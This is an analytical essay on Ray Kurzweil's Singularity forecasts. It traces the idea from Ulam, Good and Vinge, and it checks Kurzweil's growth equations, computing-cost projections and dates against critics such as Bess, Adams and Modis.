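# Kurzweil's Singularity as a Basis for Long-Range Technological Forecasting, and Its Critics

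## What is the Singularity, and what does Kurzweil mean by it?

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical period in which machine intelligence outgrows human intelligence and the pace of technological change permanently transforms human life. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the idea its best-known form and a date, around 2045. He expects people to have merged with their machines by then, multiplying their own intelligence. He thinks this combined intelligence will then spread from Earth into the rest of the universe. He extrapolates this forecast mainly from the record of how computers have improved, and uses it as a premise for further claims about what civilization will be able to do in the distant future.

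Kurzweil, born in New York in 1948, came to forecasting from engineering. In the 1970s his company developed software that could read print in any ordinary typeface, and he built it into a machine that read books aloud to blind people. In the 1980s he made synthesizers that imitated acoustic instruments. He has worked at Google since 2012. He has said that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong, which gives inventors a practical reason to study trends.

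Kurzweil's *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990, though he dates it to 1989) predicted machines far more intelligent than people in the first half of the twenty-first century. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) described a growing intimacy between biological and artificial intelligence. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) set out the theory at length, and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) restated it.

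### The curves behind the forecast

A quantity grows linearly when it gains the same amount in every period, and exponentially when it grows by the same factor. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil illustrates the difference with a lake whose lily pads double every few days. The owner sees pads on less than 1% of the water and goes on holiday. Starting from about 0.8%, the pads cover only 13% of the lake after four doublings, but all of it after seven, and the owner returns to find the fish dead. Kurzweil thinks most forecasters make the same mistake of assuming that the current rate of change will hold, so they miss nearly everything that happens at the end.

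His parable stops when the lake is full, but on a real lake the pads would spread more slowly before then, as space ran short. Such growth follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. The standard form is the logistic curve. One with a starting value of 1 and a ceiling of 100 has the value 100 × 2ᵗ / (99 + 2ᵗ) after *t* periods.

| Period | Doubling without limit | S-curve with a ceiling of 100 |
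|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 24.4 |
| 7 | 128 | 56.4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 91.2 |

Someone who had only the first four rows, with ordinary measurement error, could not tell which column the data came from. Forecasters who extrapolate from trends always face this problem, because past data can fit both curves even though the two futures differ enormously.

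Forecasters usually draw exponential trends on a logarithmic plot, where equal vertical distances represent equal factors, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. A quantity that doubles each period rises by about 0.3 of the distance between 1 and 10 every time, so it forms a straight line, which is easy to extend into the future. An S-curve forms a line that bends over and flattens. What Kurzweil calls the "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable, disappears on a logarithmic plot because its position on an ordinary plot depends on the scale of the axes.

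In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), a reply to the technology writer Kevin Kelly, Kurzweil agreed that an exponential looks the same everywhere. He gave the early internet as an example. When its forerunner, the Arpanet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists took an interest. Ten years later the network grew from 10 million nodes to 80 million along a curve of the same shape, with far greater consequences. The position of the knee is therefore a judgement about when growth starts to matter to society, and the shape of the curve doesn't determine it.

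Moore's law, the most famous example of exponential growth in technology, is the observation by Intel co-founder Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals, usually given as two years. At that rate, a chip with 1,000 transistors would have a successor with about a million after twenty years, or ten doublings. The economist John Quiggin, in a 2005 review that he republished in *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), called Moore's law the key to Kurzweil's case for artificial intelligence. Kurzweil himself uses a broader measure, price-performance, which is the amount of computation that a fixed sum of money buys. He holds that it shows double exponential growth, in which the exponential rate itself rises exponentially. The series 2, 4, 16, 256, in which each number is the square of the one before, grows this way.

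### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word "singularity" entered the discussion of technology through an obituary. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958), the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes in how people live. Ulam wrote that these seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

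That sentence is the only record of the conversation. Ulam did not say when it took place or which of the two men chose the word "singularity". Kurzweil quotes the sentence as von Neumann's own words, but it is Ulam's paraphrase, and it does not mention intelligent machines. Kurzweil explains the mathematical term with the function 1/*x*, which grows past any limit as *x* shrinks towards zero (at *x* = 0.001 it is 1,000). Near an *essential* singularity, a function instead comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. If Ulam meant "essential" strictly, which he may not have, the metaphor is about unpredictability more than size.

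The British statistician I. J. Good introduced machines into the idea. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces Good's version back to 1959, but the text usually quoted is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention that people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. (Kurzweil uses the passage as an epigraph in 2005, but ends it just before the proviso.) Good thought it more likely than not that someone would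 build the machine within the twentieth century. His premises imply that each machine could design a better one, but not how much better or how soon.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, linked the word "singularity" to intelligent machines. He first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, and wrote a short piece on the subject for *Omni* magazine in January 1983. He calls that piece his "first in-print fling" at the subject in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity* quotes its central passage. Vinge wrote that once we create intelligences greater than our own, history will reach a turning point as impenetrable to us as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole".

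Ten years later, Vinge made the full case at a symposium sponsored by NASA. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise: computers could become superhumanly intelligent, large networks and their users could "wake up" together, links between people and computers could become close enough to make the users superhuman, or biologists could improve the human brain. Vinge knew that enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising such things within thirty years, so he gave calendar dates and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He also distinguished his idea from von Neumann's, which he took to be about ordinary progress becoming very fast. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was the essence of the Singularity, and without it people would only have more technical riches than they could properly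 absorb.

### Three meanings of one word

The word "Singularity" thus came to cover three separate claims. One, *accelerating change*, is that technology improves faster and faster. Forecasters who believe this shorten other people's timetables. Kurzweil recalls a Nobel laureate telling a panel that self-replicating nanoscale machines were a hundred years away. Kurzweil agreed that they would take a hundred years of work at the current rate, but argued that the rate doubles every decade, so the work would take about twenty-five years.

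The *prediction horizon* is the claim that our models of the future stop working once minds greater than ours are making the decisions. Vinge said in a 1995 interview with *Wired* (archived by Elon University) that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". Good made a similar point in 1965. Ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, he wrote, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

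The *intelligence explosion* is a claim about a mechanism, the loop in which machines design better designers.

None of the three claims entails the others. Technology could accelerate for centuries with human engineers directing every step. A self-improving machine could appear after decades of slow progress. A single superhuman mind that never improved itself might still be enough to make the future unpredictable. In places the claims conflict, because anyone who accepts the prediction horizon cannot consistently extend a trend line past it. Public usage rarely distinguishes them. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, announced in July 2026 that the singularity had arrived, he added that it was part of one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point, which describes accelerating change and is hard to recognise as Vinge's prediction horizon.

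### Kurzweil's version

Kurzweil's Singularity is based on accelerating change. He describes the Singularity as the nearly vertical phase of exponential growth, when technology appears to expand at infinite speed, although he insists that the actual rates stay finite. The intelligence explosion is secondary in his account. Critics had objected that acceleration must stop once it becomes too fast for humans to follow, and Kurzweil replies that machines which redesign themselves will take over at that point and sustain it. These machines continue the existing historical trend, unlike Good's machine, which breaks with the past.

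He also differs over who becomes superintelligent. In *The Singularity Is Near* he expects billions of nanobots, robots about the size of blood cells, to work in the brain's capillaries and connect its neurons to artificial intelligence. The biological part of a person's thinking has a roughly fixed capacity, while the artificial part would at least double every year and so come to dominate. By the end of the century, he writes, the artificial part will be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than unaided human thought. He still calls the result human because it would grow out of human civilization. Vinge, who called the same transition the end of the human era, thought that amplifying human minds might well be easier than building artificial ones, but he doubted that it would be clearly safer.

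Kurzweil uses trends in computing to predict human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity in 2045. He told Science Friday, the American radio programme, that in 1999 he had predicted that in 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine must be indistinguishable from a person in conversation, and would be able to do basically anything a human can. According to the publisher's summary of his 2024 book, AI will become superintelligent during the 2030s, and by 2045 people will connect their brains directly to it, increasing their intelligence a millionfold. In September 2026 the Hungarian technology site itmania.hu reported in *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026) that he was standing by his forecasts.

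The sixteen-year gap matters when Kurzweil's 2045 is compared with other people's dates for superintelligence, because 2045 is his date for the merger, which is a different event. By Vinge's definition, the Singularity would come as soon as machines were clearly more intelligent than people, which on Kurzweil's own timetable means the 2030s at the latest. The New Republic's *The Prophet*, a review of the 2024 book, calls his Singularity "somewhat hard to pin down by design". That is a fair description of the concept, but less so of the dates, which are more definite than those most futurists offer.

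Kurzweil places the merger inside a history of the universe that has six epochs. He defines each one by where information resides:

1. Physics and chemistry: information in the structure of atoms.
2. Biology: information in DNA.
3. Brains: information in patterns of neurons.
4. Technology: information in the designs of hardware and software.
5. The merger of technology with human intelligence, which begins with the Singularity.
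6. "The universe wakes up": intelligence spreads out from Earth and reorganises matter and energy to compute.

Each epoch supplies the means of producing the next. DNA guided the evolution of brains, and people with brains and opposable thumbs made tools. Kurzweil sees this process speeding up at every stage. He writes that the most advanced mammals gained about a cubic inch of brain matter every hundred thousand years, while computers in 2005 were doubling their capacity roughly every year. He concedes that neither brain size nor computing capacity is the same as intelligence. *At the Cusp of a New Epoch* (2024), a philosophers' review published on the Blog of the APA, shows that he still used the scheme in his newer book, nearly twenty years later. The first four epochs describe the past, or at least interpret it, and the last two are forecasts. The sixth comes entirely after the Singularity.

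### Looking past the horizon

Kurzweil and Vinge differ on how much can be known about what follows the Singularity. Vinge compared it to a black hole because no one outside a black hole can see in. He wrote in 1993 that he had "only analogies to point to" for what would happen a month or two after the event, and he thought the Singularity had already made it impossible to write realistic stories about an interstellar future. Kurzweil adopted both the term and the comparison, but he predicted what would follow in detail, including the number of calculations per second that civilization would perform in 2099.

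He knows that this needs defending. In 2005 he wrote that he had found it difficult, "although not impossible", to look beyond the event horizon, the boundary around a black hole from inside which light cannot escape. He argued that people can think abstractly enough to make meaningful statements about life after the Singularity. The *Epilogue* (2005) to the same book develops the comparison by pointing out that physicists draw conclusions about what black holes are like, although no one has ever been inside one. Citing recent physics, he also told Kelly that black holes give off a faint radiation, named after Stephen Hawking, which may carry information about the interior, so the view into even a real black hole may be very poor rather than completely blocked.

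Vinge's own 1993 essay lends Kurzweil some support. In it, Vinge guesses, for instance, that superhuman minds would copy and merge parts of themselves and communicate at rates far beyond speech. A contributor to an online debate on Vinge's idea, collected as *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, argued that ants can predict some things about people without understanding them, and that we might be able to do the same with our successors. We may therefore be able to predict some broad facts about such minds without being able to know their thoughts.

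Kurzweil's forecasts are largely of this broad kind. He estimates how much computation there will be and how far it will spread, and he asks in the epilogue how brains like ours could imagine what a civilization with such resources would think or do. But abstraction alone does not justify the comparison with physics. Physicists can reason about the inside of a black hole because they have a theory of gravity that has been tested outside it and whose equations they can also apply inside. A forecaster who wants to do the same with history needs a regularity that holds before the Singularity and can be trusted to hold after it. Kurzweil believes he has found one, which he calls the law of accelerating returns.

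## How does Kurzweil get from past trends to dates?

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is a claim about evolutionary processes, which for him include both the evolution of life and the development of technology. Each stage of such a process supplies the methods for making the next, so progress speeds up as the methods improve. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) says that the returns, such as the speed or cost-effectiveness of what the process produces, therefore grow exponentially. He adds that as a technology becomes more cost-effective, people invest more money in improving it, which makes its growth double exponential.

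Adam Becker's chapter *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), which is critical of Kurzweil, illustrates the basic mechanism with pottery furnaces, which let people smelt metal and eventually replace stone tools with bronze and steel. Computers contribute more directly to their own improvement. In his talk *The Intelligent Universe* (2002), Kurzweil said that engineers designed the first computers with pencil and paper and built them with screwdrivers and wire. Fifty years later, he said, a designer chose some high-level parameters and software worked out twelve levels of intermediate design.

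Hardly anyone disputes that better tools help people make better tools, but Kurzweil also needs to argue that this help stays large enough, for long enough, to keep growth exponential.

### Five paradigms and a sixth

Kurzweil concedes that any single technology follows an S-curve, and that transistors on a flat chip will eventually run short of room. But engineers can then switch to a different method of doing the same task, which he calls a new paradigm. The new method starts its own S-curve as the old one levels off, and he argues that the whole series stays exponential. He finds five paradigms in the history of computing and proposes a sixth.

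| Paradigm | Kurzweil's example |
|---|---|
| Electromechanical calculators | The machines that processed the 1890 US census |
| Relays | A British code-breaking machine of the Second World War |
| Vacuum tubes | The computer with which CBS predicted Eisenhower's election |
| Transistors | The machines used in the first space launches |
| Integrated circuits | The personal computer on which he dictated the essay |
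| Three-dimensional circuits | Proposed as the successor to flat chips |

Moore's law describes only the fifth of these. To compare all five, Kurzweil plotted the computing speed that $1,000 bought, adjusted for inflation, in 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers. He expected a straight line on a logarithmic plot, but the line curved upwards. Price-performance had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he said that neither the world wars nor the Great Depression visibly affected the curve. He takes this smoothness as a sign that the trend depends on something deeper than the plans of particular companies.

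Kurzweil also expects each replacement to arrive on time, because people have a stronger motive to pay for research into the next paradigm once they can see the current one ending. For example, engineers shrank vacuum tubes until the tubes could no longer hold a vacuum, and by then transistors were already used in radios and other small niches. In 2001 he expected Moore's law to end no later than 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over. He thought a cubic inch of circuitry made from carbon nanotubes (tiny cylinders of carbon atoms) would be a million times more powerful than a human brain.

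A chain of S-curves doesn't have to add up to an exponential, though. Suppose a new paradigm arrives every twenty years. Successive ceilings of 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 would give exponential growth, but ceilings of 100, 200 and 300 would give only linear growth, even though engineers had overcome every limit they met. The argument therefore holds only if each new paradigm beats the last by a similar *factor* and the delays between paradigms don't keep growing. Kurzweil's evidence is that computing has passed through four such changes and kept its pace. Whether his data show the same thing outside computing is a separate dispute.

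### The mathematics of acceleration

In his 2001 essay Kurzweil models the growth of computing with *W*, the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and *V*, their price-performance. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that people add to their knowledge at a rate proportional to the computing power they have:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V

Here dW/dt is the rate at which *W* grows with time *t*, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. Together the equations give dW/dt = c₁c₂W. A quantity that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, like savings at compound interest:

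W = W₀ exp(c₁c₂t)

W₀ is the knowledge at the start, and exp(x) means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. The doubling time in this model never changes, so it can't explain the upward curve on Kurzweil's logarithmic plot. He therefore adds *N*, the money spent on computing, and lets it grow exponentially on its own account. Knowledge now grows in proportion to both the power of each machine and the number of machines that people can afford:

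N = c₃ exp(c₄t) and dW/dt = c₂NV

The solution is an exponential inside an exponential, in which *A* is another constant:

W = A exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) exp(c₄t)]

In 2001, Kurzweil published an incorrect solution to his equations, in which the exponent grows only with the square of time. Sandberg (2009) repeats the error in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. This solution grows faster than an ordinary exponential but much more slowly than the double exponential that the equations imply. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to Kurzweil's book of that year, gives the double exponential.

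Neither model reaches infinity at a finite date, but the rule dW/dt = kW² does. Its solution, W = W₀/(1 − kW₀t), becomes infinite when *t* reaches 1/(kW₀). The table compares four rules, each starting from W = 1 with the constants set to 1.

| Rule for dW/dt | Solution | Value at t = 0.99 | Value at t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| √W | (1 + t/2)² | 2.2 | 4 |
| W (exponential) | exp(t) | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| W exp(t) (double exponential) | exp(exp(t) − 1) | 5.4 | 595 |
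| W² | 1/(1 − t) | 100 | None: infinite at t = 1 |

Under the W² rule, knowledge doubles after half a unit of time, again after another quarter, and again after another eighth. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into one unit. In a double exponential, the doublings also get shorter, but much more slowly. The hundredth takes about half as long as the fiftieth, and no finite period contains infinitely many of them. Kurzweil's Singularity is therefore not a singularity in the mathematical sense, as he says himself.

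Only a small change in assumptions separates these outcomes. The roboticist Hans Moravec studied similar equations in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). He began from the idea that innovations multiply one another's effects, so that computing power grows exponentially with knowledge. If computers then do the research, knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date. He thought this assumption too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete, but the infinity remained until he had weakened the assumption almost to Kurzweil's version. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) showed that any power of *W* above 1 produces an infinity. With an exponent of 1.1 it comes at t = 10, and with 1.01 at t = 100.

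*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* rules out solutions in which knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date, because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. That is a sensible reason to distrust the end of the curve, but it doesn't show that the equations are wrong before then. Sandberg asks why spending on computers should grow at a steady rate regardless of knowledge, when more knowledge ought to make the economy richer and so increase that spending. If spending did rise with knowledge, Kurzweil's own model would reach infinity at a finite date.

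An exponent below 1 has the opposite effect. Under the √W rule in the table, knowledge still helps people find more knowledge, but each addition helps less than the last, and growth falls behind any exponential. So the most persuasive part of Kurzweil's case, that tools help people build better tools, fits slow growth, exponential growth and a mathematical explosion equally well. He gets an exponential by assuming exact proportionality, and the evidence for that assumption is its fit to past data.

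### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil applies the same reasoning to technical progress as a whole. He holds that the rate of progress doubles about every decade, although he admits that this is harder to measure than the price of computing. He concludes that the twenty-first century will see "something like 20,000 years of progress" at the rate of the year 2000.

The sum is easy to check. If the rate in 2000 is 1, then after *t* years it is 2 raised to the power t/10. Adding up the progress over the whole century gives

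∫₀¹⁰⁰ 2^(t/10) dt = (10/ln 2) × (2¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 14,800 years

Kurzweil probably simplified the calculation by counting every year of a decade at the rate reached at the decade's end. Over a century, this gives 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024), or 20,460, years of progress. The same method gives 20 years of progress by 2010, 60 by 2020 and 100 by 2025. That matches the twenty-five-year estimate he gave the Nobel laureate who expected self-replicating nanomachines to take a century, though proper integration gives thirty years.

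This error matters less than the doubling time. In a mailing-list message, *Re: Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, Jim Fehlinger (2000) found that a smooth exponential whose rate doubles every 9.6 years, instead of every ten, gives about 19,400 years of progress. A doubling time of twelve years would give only about 5,600. No one can measure "progress" well enough to tell ten years from twelve, so all we can safely conclude from the premise is that the total would be many times a hundred years.

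If the rate of progress has always doubled every decade, the latest decade contains as much progress as all earlier time put together. Princeton CITP's *How Much Progress?* applied this reasoning to 1992 to 2002 and concluded that Kurzweil must be badly wrong. Kurzweil can partly answer this objection, because he thinks the doubling used to be slower. In 2002 he put the whole twentieth century at about 20 years of progress at the 2000 rate, whereas a steady doubling every decade would give 14.4. Even on his figure, the 1990s would account for more than a third of the progress in a century that produced aeroplanes, antibiotics and nuclear power.

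Fehlinger ran the curve from an earlier starting point. In Robert Heinlein's novel *The Door into Summer*, written in 1956, household robots are on sale by 1970. They had still not arrived in 2000, although the curve implies about 350 years of progress at the 1956 rate by then. Fehlinger imagined Heinlein deciding that 350 years "ain't what it's cracked up to be". Even a large number of such years may be of very little use in predicting whether a particular invention will exist.

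The historian Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, objects that the scheme leads to absurd results. Kurzweil had said that people would match the progress of the twentieth century in 14 years, "and then again in 7 years". Bess continues the halving for fifteen steps and finds that, about 27 years from the start, a twentieth century's worth of change would take about eight hours.

If the rate of progress doubles every decade, however, the time needed for each successive block of progress in the table doesn't keep halving. The table divides future progress into equal blocks, each equivalent to 20 years of progress at the 2000 rate, which is Kurzweil's estimate of the total progress made in the twentieth century.

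| Block of progress | Years needed if the rate doubles every decade | Years needed if each block takes half as long |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 | 14 |
| 2 | 6.6 | 7 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 0.88 |
| 15 | 0.95 | 0.00085 |
| Total for 15 blocks | 44.5 | 28.0 |

Only the second block takes close to half as long as the one before it, and the fifteenth takes about eleven months. If every block took half as long as the last, as Bess assumes, infinitely many would fit into 28 years. He has therefore turned Kurzweil's exponential growth into growth that becomes infinite by a finite date, which Kurzweil rejects. Kurzweil invited the misreading by quoting the two numbers that look most like the start of a halving series.

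With the arithmetic corrected, Bess's century of progress in eight hours would still come, but not until the 2140s if the rate of progress doubles every decade, and sooner if the doubling time shrinks. Kurzweil would not be embarrassed by this result, since in 2001 he imagined scientists who had become a million times more intelligent and a million times faster, and who would make a century of progress in an hour. Readers who find that absurd will side with Bess, but they need a reason why it can't happen.

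Bess compares the trend to a nuclear chain reaction, which doubles very quickly until it uses up its fuel or blows the fuel apart. Kurzweil replies that the resources of an evolutionary process are "relatively unbounded", because the process draws on its own growing order and on the variety of its surroundings. He accepts that matter and energy limit computation, but calculates that civilization won't approach that limit this century. They disagree about how far away the limit is, which can't be determined from the growth curve.

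### From calculations per second to 2029 and 2045

To turn a trend in computing into dates for intelligence, Kurzweil needs to know how much computing a brain does. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. By 2005 he had settled on 10¹⁶ as enough to reproduce what every region of the brain does. Copying the detailed behaviour of every neuron and connection would take about 10¹⁹. For the whole human race, he multiplies 10¹⁶ by ten billion people to get 10²⁶.

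He then fits a double exponential to the machines of the twentieth century. If *S* is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, his formula is

log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 10⁻⁵ (about one a day) | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 10¹⁶ (one brain) | 11 months |
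| 2029 | 10¹⁸ (about 100 brains) | 10 months |
| 2045 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 8 months |
| 2049 | 10²⁶ (all human brains) | 8 months |

On this curve, $1,000 buys the computing capacity of one brain in 2023. Kurzweil predicts human-level AI six years later, in 2029, because it also requires software, which he expected to be ready by the end of the 2020s.

Kurzweil takes more steps to date the Singularity. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs them from his 2005 book on its page *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. He expects the world to spend at least a trillion dollars a year on computation by 2030, or a billion times $1,000. In the early 2030s, he expects each $1,000 to buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second, so a year's production will total at least 10²⁶, equal to the capacity of all living human brains. He doesn't consider that profound enough to count as the Singularity.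 By the mid-2040s, he expects each $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, bringing a year's production to 10³⁵, a billion times the capacity of all human brains. He calls this expansion the Singularity and dates it to 2045.

Kurzweil does not consider machines that match all of humanity disruptive enough, but AI Impacts can find no reason to set the threshold at a billion times that level. The choice does look arbitrary, but it changes the date only modestly because Kurzweil assumes such rapid growth. His curve rises a thousandfold in about seven years during the 2040s, so a threshold of a million would move the date to the late 2030s and a threshold of a trillion to the early 2050s. For the same reason, an error in the brain estimate has little effect on his dates. If a brain needs 10¹⁹ calculations per second instead of 10¹⁶, the date when $1,000 buys that capacity moves back by less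 than nine years.

The dates are far more sensitive to the shape of the curve. If the doubling time of price-performance had stayed at the formula's value for 2000, about 1.2 years, $1,000 would buy the computing capacity of one human brain in 2026, only three years late, but that of all human brains only in 2066. So whether the Singularity comes early or late depends mostly on the second level of exponential growth. In the introduction to *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil describes the trend since 1939 as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic plot, which is how ordinary exponential growth appears, but he still keeps the date of 2045.

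Other choices are less visible. Kurzweil's figures after 2000 assume a simpler kind of calculation, suited to imitating networks of neurons, which he takes to be at least a hundred times cheaper than the ordinary kind. By his estimate, this assumption shifts his dates by about six years. The 2005 book is also inconsistent. Its main argument has $1,000 buying 10²⁶ calculations per second by the mid-2040s, but the formula in its appendix doesn't reach that level until 2049. At the formula's value for 2045, a trillion dollars would buy about 24 million times the capacity of all human brains, instead of the billion times in the main argument. Hardware has also fallen behind the formula, according to Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), which puts the best price-performance of 2023 at a hundredth of the level the formula predicts.

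### From computing power to intelligence

All these numbers measure how fast machines can calculate, but a machine that calculates as fast as a brain may still be unable to do what a brain does. Kurzweil acknowledged this in 2001, when he called the hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" and said that the software of intelligence was even more important.

Kurzweil proposed copying the software from the brain. Researchers could slice a frozen brain into thin layers and record every connection. By about 2030, he expected billions of nanobots to scan a living brain from inside its capillaries. Engineers would work out how each region processes information and then run the same methods on much faster hardware. He cited an early success by Lloyd Watts and his colleagues, who had modelled about fifteen regions that process sound. Their model performed reasonably well when they compared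 it with human hearing.

Kurzweil argues that reverse-engineering the brain is manageable because the genome that guides its construction is small. The genome holds about 800 million bytes, and he thinks that removing its repetitions would leave about 23 million, less than a word processor program. An adult brain contains millions of times more information than the genome, but he attributes the difference to partly random wiring that experience then organises. If he is right, engineers need to discover only the brain's design and how it learns, and can leave the rest to training.

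Kurzweil relies on the Human Genome Project for the timetable. Critics had calculated from the speed of the early equipment that the work would take thousands of years, but the speed doubled every year and the scientists finished on schedule. He points out that the resolution of brain scans and the size of brain databases were also doubling about once a year. This is good evidence that scientists will soon have a great deal of data about the brain, but weaker evidence that they will understand it. Kurzweil himself remarked in the same 2002 talk that researchers had most of the genome's data but had not yet worked out how it functions. AI Impacts notes that he never measures software progress in years or compares it with hardware progress, so his argument can't show that the two will be ready together.

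In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil credits better algorithms and very large datasets for the breakthroughs that let AI write essays and pass bar exams. Engineers achieved these breakthroughs without a detailed map of the brain. The forecast for 2029 therefore no longer depends on the success of brain scanning, but it also can no longer use brain scanning as the basis for its timetable.

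## Is accelerating progress a law or a choice of data?

A century before Kurzweil, the American historian Henry Adams drew a curve of accelerating progress and read a date from it. In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), a chapter of his autobiography, he measured progress by the useful power people got from coal. He estimated that this power had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, partly because each ton yielded three or four times as much by the end. As a check, he took the 30,000 horsepower of an ocean steamer in 1905 and halved it for every ten years back to 1835. This gave 234 horsepower, which he thought accurate enough. He had no figures for the centuries before 1820, and wrote that theory "may assume what it likes" there. He expected any American alive in 2000 to control unlimited power.

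In *The Rule of Phase Applied to History* (1909), Adams predicted when the process would end. He divided the history of thought into phases and supposed that the length of each, in years, is the square root of the length of the one before. The mechanical phase ran for 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. An electric phase of about 17.5 years would follow, then an "ethereal" phase of about four, and thought would reach the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted another hundred years, the limit would come in about 2025.

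Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, count Adams as an overlooked forerunner of Kurzweil. Adams's date of 2025 comes from square roots, not from coal. His rule makes the length of each phase the square root of the one before, which is a fatal flaw because the answer then depends on the unit of time. If the mechanical phase is measured as 3,600 months, the next two phases take 60 months and about 8 months, and thought reaches its limit in 1905. Measured in decades, the same rule gives 1978.

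The coal curve was more serious, covering sixty years and six doublings, but it still failed as a forecast. The world mined roughly 0.8 billion tonnes of coal in 1900 and about 9 billion in 2023, an elevenfold increase. Doubling every ten years would have meant a five-thousandfold increase, and better engines account for only a small part of the difference.

Kurzweil's method is better than Adams's. It has a defined unit, calculations per second per dollar, and uses real machines with known prices. It also has a mechanism, the use of computers to design computers, whereas Adams had analogies with comets and electricity. But Adams also expected new sources of growth to take over from old ones. He thought electricity and radium would continue the growth that coal had begun, and he mocked the scientists of 1850 for assuming that acceleration could not last. So a long exponential record and a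 promising new source of growth are not enough to establish a law.

### The 28 milestones

Kurzweil's computing data cover little more than a century. To argue that acceleration is much older, he charts major events in the history of life and technology. Some of these charts use data from Theodore Modis, a physicist and business forecaster who became one of his most persistent critics.

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) describes how he collected 302 turning points since the Big Bang from fifteen timelines. He plotted them on a histogram and took the clusters as 28 "canonical" milestones. He acknowledges weaknesses in the data. Only twelve of the timelines were independent. One came without dates, so he supplied them himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. A third was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class.

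Modis then turned the dates into a measure of change. He assumed that a milestone is more important if it adds more complexity to the world, or if a longer time passes before the next one. This gives

complexity added = importance / time to the next milestone

He also assumed that all 28 milestones are equally important. If each has an importance of 1, the complexity it adds is 1 divided by the number of years to the next milestone.

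| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to the next | Complexity added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing press, scientific method | 539 | 316 | 0.003 |
| Industrial revolution | 223 | 123 | 0.008 |
| Modern physics, electricity, car, aeroplane | 100 | 50 | 0.020 |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 | 0.022 |
| Internet, human genome | 5 | Unknown | Unknown |

Modis fitted two curves to these values. In one, complexity grows exponentially from milestone to milestone. In the other, total complexity follows an S-curve, so the amount each milestone adds rises to a peak and then falls. The curves fit the past almost equally well, but they give very different dates for future milestones.

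| Milestone | Date on the S-curve | Date on the exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30 | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31 | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32 | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33 | 2515 | 2021 |

In a later update, *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) observes that the exponential curve predicted five new milestones by then and that none had appeared. He concludes that change is now at its peak and will begin to slow.

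His exponential differs from the one Kurzweil defends, however, because it is exponential in the *number* of the milestone. Each gap between milestones is slightly less than half the one before. Such gaps add up to a finite total, so infinitely many milestones would arrive by about 2022. This is the W² rule again, which Kurzweil rejects. The missing milestones are evidence against that kind of runaway, but not against slower exponential growth in calendar time.

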